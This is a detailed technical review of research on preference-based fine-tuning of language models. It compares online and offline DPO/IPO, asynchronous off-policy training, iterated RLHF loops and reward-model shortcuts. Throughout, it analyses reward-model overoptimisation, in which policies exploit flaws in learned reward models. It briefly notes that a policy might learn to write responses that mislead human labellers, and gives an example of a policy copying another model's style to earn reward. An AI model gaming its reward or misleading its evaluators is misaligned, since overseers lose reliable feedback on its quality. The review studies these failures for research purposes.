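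$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

DPO always rewards a larger lead for the chosen response, whereas IPO sets a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$ for that lead. At the default β of 0.1 the target is 5, so training should multiply the starting checkpoint's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 148.

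The data came from four public sets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. A gold model with 11 billion parameters learned from the human labels, then relabelled the training pairs. Offline training applied IPO to the relabelled pairs. For online training, a proxy model with 770 million parameters first learned from the same pairs. The policy, also 770 million parameters, then wrote two responses to each prompt, the proxy picked one, and IPO updated the policy.

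Tang and colleagues measured quality as the win rate, judged by the gold model, against a fixed opponent trained online with the gold model's labels. They plotted this win rate against the policy's KL divergence from the starting checkpoint. A weaker KL penalty or a longer run moves a policy further, so comparing two methods at the same training step would confuse how far each policy had moved with how much quality it had gained for that distance.

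On all four datasets, quality rose and then fell as the divergence grew, which is overoptimisation. The online runs generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on every dataset. The gap was larger on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two datasets. Poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain it, because the offline results came from a search over learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the online method used one setting that earlier work had tuned on summaries. The comparison doesn't account for the extra compute that online training needs to fit the proxy and generate text.

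### The same pairs in a different order

The online policy may simply see a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, along with the proxy's labels. At 32 pairs per step, the standard run of 4,000 steps yields 128,000 pairs. Offline training on these pairs in their original order must reproduce the online run, because it starts from the same point and makes the same updates, and it did so almost exactly. They then shuffled the pairs and trained again.

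Shuffling changes the order of the online run's data but keeps every prompt, response and label. The shuffled run barely improved on ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online run. If coverage explained the gap, the shuffled and online runs would have matched. So with this loss, the same data produced a worse policy when it was shuffled, plausibly because pairs from late in the online run compare responses that the starting checkpoint would almost never write. Changing the ratio between the probabilities of two such responses has little effect on what the checkpoint does write.

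Shuffling also moves some weak early responses to the end of training, where they might do harm. Tang and colleagues therefore tested the effect of response quality separately. They took the final online policies, which had very high win rates, sampled two new responses to every prompt, and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these better responses improved only slightly on the starting checkpoint, and every resulting policy remained far worse than the one that generated its training data.

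IPO's theory predicts more. If the source $\mu$ gives some probability to every response, the best policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\Pr[\,y\text{ beats a response from }\mu\,]/\beta\big)$$

When β is 0.1, the exponential factor is about 148 times larger for a response that wins half its comparisons than for one that always loses. This should allow a sizeable gain, but it doesn't guarantee a policy as good as $\mu$, because the formula still starts from the reference policy. Tang and colleagues conjecture that the theory fails because, in practice, a trained policy covers only a small part of the space of responses.

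They then varied the distance of the data from the starting checkpoint and the contrast within each pair.

| Who wrote the two responses | Close to the starting checkpoint | Offline result |
|---|---|---|
| The original sources | Both | Good |
| The starting checkpoint and the online policy at step 800 | One | Good; whether it beats the original pairs depends on the task |
| The online policy at steps 800 and 4,000 | Neither | Poor, despite the strong contrast |
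| The online policy at step 4,000, twice | Neither | Poor |

The original pairs are close to the starting checkpoint because it had learned to imitate both the chosen and the rejected responses in them. This closeness makes the first steps of offline training almost on-policy, which seems to matter more than absolute quality or contrast. The offline baseline in this experiment was therefore probably more favourable than training on UltraFeedback would have been.

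### Better at ranking, worse at writing

A policy trained with IPO or DPO also works as a classifier, since its implicit reward ranks any two responses. Tang and colleagues considered whether online training outperforms offline training because the proxy is the better classifier. The proxy was more accurate, scoring roughly 70% to 90% on its training pairs, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. The proxy's accuracy on the online policy's new responses fell as that policy drifted, which helps explain the overoptimisation.

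But among the offline policies, those that ranked the pairs more accurately did not write noticeably better responses. The online policies wrote the best responses, even though they ranked the same fixed pairs correctly a little less than half the time.

For example, suppose training makes the chosen response 10 times less likely and the rejected one 1,000 times less likely. The chosen response's log-probability has risen by $\log 100$, or 4.6, relative to the rejected one's, and the policy classifies the pair correctly. Yet it writes the chosen response less often than before, and the probability that both have lost goes to other responses, good or bad. Tang and colleagues found signs of this in their runs, where the chosen responses in the fixed dataset became less likely under every method, most steeply offline.

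Online training compares responses that the policy is currently likely to write, so each comparison shifts probability among those responses. It doesn't produce a good classifier of a fixed dataset, because the pairs keep changing as the policy improves. None of the policies, online or offline, could rank its own samples significantly better than chance, although a theoretically optimal policy would. Accuracy on the preference pairs is a poor guide to text quality for a developer choosing among DPO checkpoints.

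### Changing the loss and the size of the policy

Pushing down the rejected response could itself cause the trouble. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that only trains the model to imitate the better of the two responses. The gap between online and offline training remained on two tasks and disappeared on Chatbot Arena. But training on the shuffled online pairs now matched online training, so the order of the responses no longer mattered, even though the choice of responses still did. This suggests that badly timed pairs hurt under IPO mainly because IPO pushes down the rejected responses.

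Tang and colleagues also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, using the same proxy. On two of three tasks, the larger policies recovered much of the performance lost to shuffling. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training closed more slowly. Larger models may therefore learn fairly well from badly ordered data but still do worse when the data lacks the right responses. The harm from shuffling could be smaller still in today's much larger models. These scaling results and the split between ranking and writing both come from T5, an older model family, and need repeating before anyone applies them to a frontier model.

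### When fresh samples matter

At about the same time, Tajwar and colleagues studied when sampling new responses helps. They started with a toy problem in which a response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the reward is known exactly. In one version the best responses are unlikely under the starting policy, and in the other they are already common. They kept the size of each update fixed and varied how many responses they sampled at a time. With a larger batch, the later updates use responses from an older policy. Smaller, fresher batches worked better in both versions, but stale responses did much less harm when good responses were common from the start.

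They repeated the test on language models with an artificial preference about length. Here they trained the policy using a reward model that had learned from preference pairs, as in real RLHF.

| Problem | What the labels favour | Where the labelled pairs lie | Effect of fresher samples with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | The shortest response | Near the starting checkpoint | Faster and better |
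| Mode Length | The average length, 203 | Near the starting checkpoint | Little difference |
| Skew Length | The shortest response | Mostly much shorter than the starting checkpoint writes | Faster and better, with larger gaps in the reward model's score |

Fresh samples help when the policy starts at a length of around 200 and the best length is zero. Once the policy writes somewhat shorter responses, its next samples include even shorter ones, which the reward model can rank. If the policy already writes at the best length, old samples work as well as new ones.

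This works only if the reward model stays accurate along the way. "Shorter is better" holds at every length, so a reward model that learns it from long responses extrapolates correctly to short ones. In the five-level example, the preference reversed outside the data, and sampling moved the policy in the wrong direction. The length problems therefore favor on-policy training. Tajwar and colleagues did not vary the quality of the reward model, and they advise collecting preference data with broader coverage than the starting policy provides.

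The advantage also appeared with more realistic preferences. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters reached a higher gold reward when trained on fresher samples with either of two algorithms.

### The negative gradient

Methods that sample from the policy often differ from offline methods in both their data and their loss. Tajwar and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences. They use "negative gradient" for any part of an update that lowers a response's probability. DPO and IPO have one because they lower the probability of the rejected response relative to the chosen one. PPO also has one because it lowers the probability of responses that score below average. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone has none, and neither does reward-weighted regression (RWR), which imitates the policy's own samples with more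 weight on the high-scoring ones.

In purely offline tests, DPO clearly beat imitation of the chosen responses on Min Length and Skew Length and roughly tied with it on Mode Length. DPO also did better on AlpacaFarm and on UltraFeedback with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In the toy problem, an imitation method came close to IPO when it was given an explicit penalty on rejected responses. So changing only the loss can give an offline method part of the benefit that people attribute to on-policy training.

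The UltraFeedback run also qualifies Tang and colleagues' finding that chosen responses become less likely. With Pythia on AlpacaFarm, DPO lowered the likelihood of both responses in the pair. With Mistral on UltraFeedback, it raised the likelihood of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model and to UltraFeedback's more distinct responses, such as one from GPT-4 paired with one from GPT-3.5. Off-policy pairs can have an advantage in this respect, because two samples from one policy are often alike.

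The next table combines the two ingredients. Higher is better for the toy reward, lower for the lengths.

| Method | Samples from the policy | Negative gradient | Toy reward | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | No | Yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| RWR | Yes | No | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

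On Min Length, offline DPO reached the same length as on-policy DPO but took 1.3 hours instead of 0.4. It also finished well ahead of PPO and RWR, which did sample fresh responses, so the choice of loss mattered more on this task than fresh sampling. On Skew Length, offline DPO levelled off while on-policy DPO reached zero, but the offline figure has a spread of 14.0, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

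### Why both ingredients might help

Tajwar and colleagues explain the two effects with one idea. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the penalty, the RLHF objective for a prompt equals

$$-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*\big]+\beta\log Z(x)$$

and the last term doesn't depend on the policy. Maximising the objective therefore means minimising the KL divergence from the policy to the target, averaged over the policy's own samples. Researchers call this the reverse KL. It is mode-seeking, which means that the policy tends to concentrate on one kind of good response. Offline imitation minimises the forward KL, which averages over the target's responses and is mode-covering: it tries to raise every good response at once.

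Suppose a policy writes a poor response A 89% of the time, a good response B 10% of the time and an equally good response C 1% of the time, and the target probabilities are 10%, 45% and 45%. One gradient step on the forward KL, with a learning rate of 1 on each response's logit, raises the log-probability of B by 1.14 and of C by 1.23, relative to A. The same step on the reverse KL raises B by 0.71 and C by 0.44, so it favours the good response that the policy already writes more often.

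Tajwar and colleagues argue that this commitment lets a policy move probability quickly. They prove this only under certain conditions, and in the example the forward KL moves faster. For DPO-style losses, they prove only that there is some dataset on which the negative gradient widens the lead. The idea is useful for picturing the results but doesn't fully explain them. It also implies a drawback, since a policy that settles on B produces fewer chances to compare B with C.

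### Fresh labels from another model

In the simulations so far, all labels for fresh samples derive from the fixed pairs. In 2024, Guo and colleagues used a separate model as the labeller in their online version of DPO. PaLM 2 L labelled new responses from a much smaller policy, PaLM 2 XS. Human raters then compared the trained policy's responses with those from offline DPO, which was trained on the existing human labels.

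| Task | Online DPO wins | Ties | Offline DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% |

The advantage held for IPO and for a third loss on summaries. Offline DPO's win rate against the starting checkpoint dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving.

This comparison changes the labeller as well as the responses, and a further test suggests that the labeller accounts for much of online DPO's advantage. Human raters gave online DPO's summaries 3.95 out of 5 when PaLM 2 L supplied the labels, but 3.41 when the weaker PaLM 2 XS did. Offline DPO, which used old samples with human labels, scored about the same as the latter, at 3.46. An offline run on the fixed pairs with PaLM 2 L's labels would separate the two effects more cleanly.

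Guo and colleagues also trained online DPO with a fixed reward model that had been trained on PaLM 2 L's labels for older responses. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons against the one trained with labels directly from PaLM 2 L. The preferences came from the same model in both cases, so the weaker result probably arose because the reward model had to generalise from old responses to new ones.

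Some later papers keep the fresh responses but change the feedback. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaced the AI's choice between two responses with a score for each and reported better results than Guo and colleagues' method. Their loss is a weighted form of imitation, a type that did worse in Tajwar and colleagues' tests, so the richer labels may compensate for a weaker loss. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses newer models, with Claude Opus 4.5 giving written feedback on research plans from Claude Haiku 4.5. Its baselines train on scores from Opus or from Haiku itself, so they test the choice of judge rather than the age of the responses. The closest repeat of the basic comparison on a newer model is Kim and colleagues' 2026 experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in which two rounds of fresh pairs beat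 three passes over fixed ones. This supports the general advantage of fresh data, though that 8-billion-parameter model, released in 2024, is also dated.

### How old a sample can be

Strictly on-policy training is slow because every update has to wait for new responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that with reasoning models, one long answer can hold up the rest of its batch. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by generating responses and updating the policy at the same time, so the policy learns from responses that a slightly older version of it generated. According to *AsyncFlow* (2025), the developers of Kimi K1.5 and Seed1.5-Thinking both relaxed the on-policy requirement in this way.

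The 2024 simulations showed some tolerance for off-policy data. When Tang and colleagues shuffled their online pairs slightly, performance held steady, but it fell with heavier shuffling. Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO, with its filter on outdated responses, could use each response for eight updates with little loss in performance. An imitation method did better with two updates per response than with one, but worse with many. However, PPO learned more slowly on Min Length when batches grew from 64 to 256 responses, even though the oldest samples were then only three updates old.

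Newer methods extend the limit much further by correcting for the age of the samples. They usually weight each response by the kind of probability ratio that Ackermann and colleagues used to reweight old pairs. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that this correction has the same problem, because a few enormous weights dominate the update as samples age. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, measures how severe the problem is. A hundred responses with equal weights count as 100, but if one has a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, they count as about four. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate when this number falls and report stable training on samples up to 128 steps old.

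*COPC* (2026) corrects a second error in PPO. Even with the right weight, a token's estimated value can reflect how the older policy would have continued the response. Correcting both errors gave gains that persisted at 64 steps of delay, and training ran 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method equals or beats GRPO, a common on-policy algorithm, on competition mathematics and code. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) instead overlaps generation and training only within each round, so that every batch still comes from a single version of the policy.

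These numbers don't transfer directly to preference data. The number of steps is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved, because 64 small updates can change it less than three large ones. Much of this work also concerns mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and a correct proof is still correct when the policy that wrote it is 100 steps out of date. With a learned reward model, the correction can account for the age of the sample, but it doesn't fix errors in the score.

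## Simulations of repeated rounds: what is lost when responses are not regenerated

New labels on the current policy's responses can correct errors in the reward model's scores. But each round of labelling and retraining also changes the next round's data, because the reward model influences the policy's responses, which then become the reward model's training data. This self-induced distribution shift occurs even if the prompts and the labeller never change.

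In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this process and varied what carried over from each round to the next.

### The loop as an algorithm

Call the starting checkpoint $\pi_0$. Round $k$ has five steps:

1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the latest policy, $\pi_{k-1}$.
2. Ask the labeller which response in each pair is better.
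3. Add the new pairs to those from earlier rounds, or throw the old ones away.
4. Train a new reward model on the resulting dataset, starting from the same initial model every time.
5. Restart the policy from $\pi_0$ or continue from $\pi_{k-1}$, and train it with PPO on the new reward model's scores. The result is $\pi_k$.

Stopping after one round gives ordinary RLHF with a fixed reward model.

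In the simulation, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels and measured true quality. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in a repeat of the experiment. Each round used 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, with one pair of responses per instruction, and trained the policy for 6,000 steps of PPO. Wolf and colleagues scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps to plot true reward against distance from the starting checkpoint. They ran nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

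The KL weight β was only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 subtracted 0.02 points from the policy's reward. Responses had at most 256 tokens, so at this divergence the policy assigned its own tokens, on average, at least twice the probability that the starting checkpoint did. Such a weak penalty suits a study of overoptimisation, but it lets the policy drift further than a developer who wanted a good model would probably allow.

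### True reward over four rounds

After one round, the true reward rose, then collapsed, turning negative beyond a divergence of about 200. The scores have no natural zero, so the collapse matters more than the sign. By the fourth round, average true reward stayed positive at high divergence in every variant that restarted the policy from its initial checkpoint. The reward model's scores moved closer to the gold model's with each round. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

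Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores, which can differ even when the averages agree. They rescaled both models' scores to the same mean and variance and measured the remaining difference with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. Within each round, the difference grew again once the policy had moved past the kind of responses in the reward model's training data, and it grew fastest in the first round. Distribution shift would produce this pattern. However, the statistic doesn't match the two sets of scores response by response, so a reward model that ranked every response backwards could still have the right distribution.

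### Fresh responses, or just more of them?

The variants below all restart the policy and use only the newest reward model. They differ in the pairs that train it.

| Training data for the reward model | Pairs | Who wrote the responses | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1,000 | Starting checkpoint | Negative beyond a divergence of about 200 |
| Round 4, latest pairs only | 1,000 | Policy from round 3 | Stays positive |
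| Round 4, equal samples from every round | 1,000 | Starting checkpoint and policies from rounds 1 to 3 | Stays positive, slightly higher than with latest pairs only |
| Round 4, all pairs pooled | 4,000 | Starting checkpoint and policies from rounds 1 to 3 | Highest, especially at divergences of 50 to 200 |

Pooling led from the second round onwards, but it adds fresh responses and more data at the same time. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that more training data can reduce overoptimisation even in a single round, and Wolf and colleagues attribute pooling's advantage to the larger dataset. They did not include a reward model trained on 4,000 pairs from the starting checkpoint, which would have separated the two causes.

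The improvement from round 1 to "latest pairs only" is cleaner evidence that fresh responses help, because both use 1,000 pairs, the same size of reward model and the same starting point for the policy. New prompts probably don't explain the improvement, since the published algorithm samples responses to the same set of prompts in every round. One test also allowed each prompt to appear only once in the mixed sample, a restriction that makes sense only if prompts recur. Wolf and colleagues don't explicitly say that they kept the same 1,000 prompts, but even a new draw would have left the number of prompts unchanged. The main weakness is that "latest pairs only" was run with four seeds instead of eight.

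The mixed sample did slightly better than 1,000 pairs from the latest policy, even though only about 250 of its pairs came from that policy. The difference is small enough to be noise, but it has a plausible explanation. A restarted policy begins at the starting checkpoint and produces responses like those of earlier policies as it trains, so the reward model has to rank responses well throughout training. Pairs from the latest policy mostly cover the kinds of responses produced near the end. A developer who discards the old pairs after each round is probably throwing away useful labels.

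Wolf and colleagues also tried to carry information forward by combining the reward models themselves. They averaged the scores of all the reward models so far, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' parameters. With 70 million parameters, neither kind of averaging clearly beat using the newest reward model alone. With 160 million, the average score and the lowest score both came close to pooling by the fourth round, but both methods require running every past reward model on each response.

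### Restarting or continuing the policy

Restarting the policy from its initial checkpoint each round was the safest choice. When the policy continued from the previous round, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A control that used the same mixed data but restarted the policy improved in every round.

The exact solution on which DPO rests helps explain the damage. Suppose each round measures KL divergence from the policy it started with and trains to the optimum. Then

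$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j(x,y)\Big)$$

where $r_j$ is the reward model from round $j$. A policy that continues accumulates the scores of every reward model so far, including the bad ones. If $r_1$ overrates some kind of response, later reward models have to underrate it by the same amount just to cancel the error. After a restart, only $r_k$ appears in the exponent. The sum also equals $k$ times the average score, so continuing for $k$ rounds amounts to training on the average reward model with a KL penalty $k$ times weaker.

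For example, suppose the starting checkpoint writes a good response ten times as often as one that exploits a flaw in the reward model, and each round of training with that flaw multiplies the odds of the exploit by 20. After one round, the exploit is twice as common as the good response. After four such rounds, it is 16,000 times as common, and 1,000 new pairs have an 88% chance of containing no good response for the labeller to prefer.

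Wolf and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses during prolonged training. They tried a compromise that starts each round partway between the previous round's initial and final parameters. Performance improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but seeds that had badly overoptimised did not recover. Restarting also has a drawback, because it discards the previous round's training and limits how much the policy can improve.

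### Larger models, human labellers and more rounds

A 410-million-parameter policy is tiny by current standards, and the size of these effects may not carry over to larger models. Larger reward models gave higher true reward, so the loop was partly making up for the weakness of a very small reward model. But a more capable policy might find flaws in the reward model that this one could not. Larger simulations would be needed to determine which effect matters more.

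The simulated labeller applies the same standard in every round, whereas human labellers disagree with one another. A policy trained for human approval may also learn to write responses that mislead the labellers, and new labels would then repeat the error. The gold model is itself a learned reward model, so its scores at a divergence of 200 may be poor extrapolations. The experiment had no human ratings to check them against.

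Four rounds are too few to show whether the loop eventually settles. Wolf and colleagues connect the loop to performative prediction, the theory of predictions that change what they predict. In this theory, a reward model is stable if retraining it on pairs generated by the policy it trained would produce the same reward model again. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to approach a stable reward model at a steady rate if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses.

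RLHF generally fails the last condition. With a β of 0.0001, raising one response's score by 0.001 multiplies its odds under the optimal policy by about 22,000. Stability also doesn't guarantee quality, because in the five-level example a line with slope zero is stable but gives every response the same score.

### Updating the reward model without new labels

Several groups have tried to keep the reward model current without paying for new labels. The old labels don't cover new kinds of responses, so these methods need another way to rank them.

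Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, build preference pairs from agreement among the policy's own responses. After an ordinary round of RLHF, they sample ten responses to each instruction and group those with the same meaning. If the largest group is big enough, they take its highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a random response from another group as the rejected one. They retrain the reward model on these pairs and the original labelled ones, then train the policy again from the starting checkpoint.

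With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the win rate against OpenAI's text-davinci-003 rose from 46.8% for PPO to 50.2% with a simulated judge. In a separate run with human labels and human judges, it rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. The test had 805 instructions, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the human result could easily be due to chance.

Agreement is a reasonable substitute when a question has one right answer and the policy usually finds it. But if the policy gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, and the developer keeps only instructions on which at least six of ten responses agree, about 79% of the resulting pairs would favour the wrong answer. For open-ended requests, ten good responses may all differ in meaning, so agreement is a poor measure of their quality.

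Lang and colleagues also tested a version without these synthetic pairs. It trains the reward model to form similar internal representations of two responses to the same instruction, on the assumption that both contain the same relevant information. Its simulated win rate was 49.1%, still above PPO's. The assumption is odd because a reward model is meant to detect differences in quality between such responses.

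In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) assume the opposite, that the reward model should spread its scores for the policy's responses further apart. They found that the reward model's scores for two responses to the same query grew closer during PPO, and concluded that it was losing the ability to tell them apart. But a policy's responses also become less varied during training, which may be why the scores grew closer.

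Each of their updates has two parts:

$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\,\nabla J(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_R(\theta')$$

$J$ measures how far apart the scores for the policy's new responses are, $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the usual loss on the original labelled pairs, and η and α are step sizes. The update temporarily moves the parameters in the direction that spreads the new scores apart, computes the gradient of the loss on the original pairs at that point, and applies that gradient to the parameters as they were before the move. Dou and colleagues argue that this makes the reward model learn more from the original pairs that help it separate new responses.

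$J$ rises whichever response gets the higher score, so the old labels remain the only evidence about which response is better. It also isn't clear that the update has the intended effect. With a single parameter, training would stop once $\theta'$ fitted the old labels best, leaving $\theta$, the version the developer keeps, with less spread than ordinary training would give. A large network trained for one pass may behave differently.

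They repeated the process with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the starting checkpoint at these rates:

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 39% | 51% |
| 2 | 65% | 62% | 55% |
| 3 | 69% | 73% | 67% |
| 4 | 64% | 67% | 78% |
| 5 | – | – | 72% |

Human judges saw the same rise and fall. The best rounds also beat ordinary PPO, winning 54% of harmlessness comparisons and losing 15%, with the rest tied. But no baseline repeated the rounds with an unadapted reward model, so the extra training may account for some of the gain. The later decline suggests that unlabelled samples can delay overoptimisation but not prevent it.

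### Treating the newer response as the better one

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the order of training, instead of a judgement, to label new pairs for the reward model. The reward model first ranks samples from the policy, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. They then pair a response from before this update with one from after it, and label the newer one as better. The reward model trains on these new pairs, except those in which it scored the older response higher by more than one standard deviation. It also trains on pairs that it had labelled earlier.

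On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 23.1% to 54.1% after two policy updates with a reward model update between them. Iterative DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2% after three policy updates. The judge, GPT-4, was not used in training, so the improvement isn't just a higher score from the reward model that trained the policy.

The before-and-after pairs seem to contribute, since the final win rate was 6.3 points lower without them. The updated reward model also worked better for a different policy, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which reached 46.8% with it and 42.0% with the original. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Nearly all of this gain came from the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. Accuracy in each of the other three categories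 changed by at most 1.2 points.

The assumption that newer responses are better holds while training is improving the policy. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, true reward eventually fell, and after that point newer responses would be worse on average. A reward model trained to prefer newer responses would then learn to prefer the ones that exploit it.

As a safeguard, Shi and colleagues keep the checkpoint that wins most often against the previous policy, and stop if it wins less than 60% of the time. But they use the same reward model to determine wins, so this check can't detect that model's mistakes. They acknowledge that unlimited iteration may cause overoptimisation. For a second pass over the data, they used the trained models only to generate new pairs, and restarted the policy and the reward model from their original versions.

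### Distilling preferences into offline training

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ask whether a developer can get the benefit of repeated rounds without generating any responses. They note that iterative DPO usually labels new samples with a separate preference model, fitted once to the original pairs, whereas offline DPO has only its implicit reward. In their tests, the separate model estimated preference probabilities more accurately than the implicit reward and was better at picking the best and worst of several responses.

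Their method, DP3O, passes those probabilities to the policy while keeping the original responses. If $\hat p$ is the separate model's probability that the chosen response is better, DP3O replaces DPO's target of 100% with

$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the original label. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\hat p$ at 70%, the target is 85%. Unlike DPO, DP3O pushes back once the policy is more confident than the target. The preference model adds no new judgements, only an estimate of which old ones were close calls.

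The main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, 4,700 training prompts and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The iterative runs sampled eight responses per prompt and spread the prompts over three rounds. The table gives each policy's average win rate against the starting checkpoint and against the chosen responses in the dataset.

| Responses | No separate preference model | Probabilities from a separate preference model |
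|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 63.3% (offline DPO) | 68.0% (DP3O) |
| Fresh, three rounds | 66.8% | 74.3% |

Standard iterative DPO, with a separate model that gives yes-or-no labels, reached 72.7%. DP3O therefore closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO, in 1.55 hours of training instead of 2.67. Zhang and colleagues call DP3O and iterative DPO comparable, which overstates DP3O's performance on these numbers.

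The separate model's better preference signal added 4.7 points with fixed responses and 7.5 with fresh ones. Fresh responses added 3.5 points without the separate model and 6.3 with it, although the iterative runs also benefited from pairing the best and worst of eight samples. Both the better signal and fresh responses seem to help, but distillation supplies only the better signal.

None of these runs received new labels from the gold model between rounds. DP3O therefore narrows the gap between a fixed dataset and fresh responses whose labels come only indirectly from the gold model. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the gold model labeled the new responses in every round, a correction that distillation lacks.

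### Loops that learn only from themselves

Without outside judgements, repeated rounds can also make a policy worse. Zhang and colleagues reran their experiment with 45% of the labels flipped at random, so a comparison that labellers would normally get right 90% of the time was right only 54% of the time. Offline DPO still beat the starting checkpoint on 52% of prompts, but iterative DPO beat it on only 24% after one round, 19% after two and 17% after three.

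The preference model was trained on these labels and then labelled every new sample itself. It picked the best and worst of eight responses using a faulty score, so it probably selected the pairs on which its mistakes were largest. The decline could not have shown up in its own scores, because the policy was being trained to do well on them. It was visible only in the scores of the gold model, which was not used in the rounds.

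Such errors are harder to undo when the responses become less varied, because labellers can't choose a response that the policy no longer generates. Pooling pairs from earlier rounds and restarting the policy both preserve some variety.

Moderate noise did less harm. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO improved in every round and finished with an average win rate of 54.4%, compared with 49.1% for offline DPO. DP3O reached 59.6% on the same noisy labels, so in this case using the old pairs better helped more than three rounds of fresh responses.

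## Tests of reward models: what they learn from the source of their training responses

Flipping labels at random adds errors that favour no particular kind of response. A reward model can also learn the wrong thing when every label is correct, if the better response in most pairs comes from the same source. It can then fit the data by recognising the source of each response, without learning much about what makes a response good.

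### The authorship shortcut

Suppose a developer builds 100 pairs, each with one response from GPT-4 and one from an old open model, and labellers prefer GPT-4's response in 90 of them. A reward model that scores responses only by how closely they read like GPT-4's will agree with 90% of the labels, both on these pairs and on held-out pairs of the same kind. But it will give equal scores to two responses from one policy that read equally like GPT-4's, so its accuracy on such pairs will be 50%, no better than chance.

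The Bradley-Terry loss determines how many points A's style is worth. The best-fitting lead $d$ satisfies $\sigma(d)=0.9$, so

$$d=\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}=\ln 9\approx 2.2$$

At this lead, the average loss is 0.33 per pair, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every response the same score. If A won every pair, a larger lead would always lower the loss, so training would keep widening the lead.

A policy can earn the 2.2 points by imitating A. If 10% of its responses read like A's at the start, the exact solution with a KL weight β of 1 multiplies the odds of that style by 9, so half its responses will have it. With β at 0.5, the share is 90%. Imitation helps if A wins because it checks its arithmetic. But if A is a better model that also happens to use bullet points, the policy can copy the bullet points and earn many of the 2.2 points without improving.

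A reward model trained on pairs from different sources learns the shortcut when style is easier to detect than quality. If the labels depend only on quality and the model can measure quality, the best fit gives A's style no bonus, however often A wins, because style adds no information once quality is known.

A reward model can't learn to favor A's style from pairs with a single source, since a bonus for that style raises both scores equally and cancels out of the loss. For the same reason, these pairs can't remove a bonus that the reward model has already learned from older data. New labels start to correct the bonus only when the policy writes in both styles, so that some new pairs compare them. The reward model can still learn other shortcuts from on-policy pairs, based on features that vary among one model's responses, such as length.

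### How strongly scores follow a model's style

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how closely reward models' scores track the writing style of particular language models. They needed a number for how much a response reads like the work of a given model $m$. They started from the log-probability that $m$ assigns to the response, and divided it by the response's length in bytes because models split text into tokens differently:

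$$s_m(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{\mathrm{bytes}(y)}\sum_t \log P_m(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Plain, common phrasing gets a high value from every model. To isolate what is particular to $m$, they subtracted the median value from a panel of other models:

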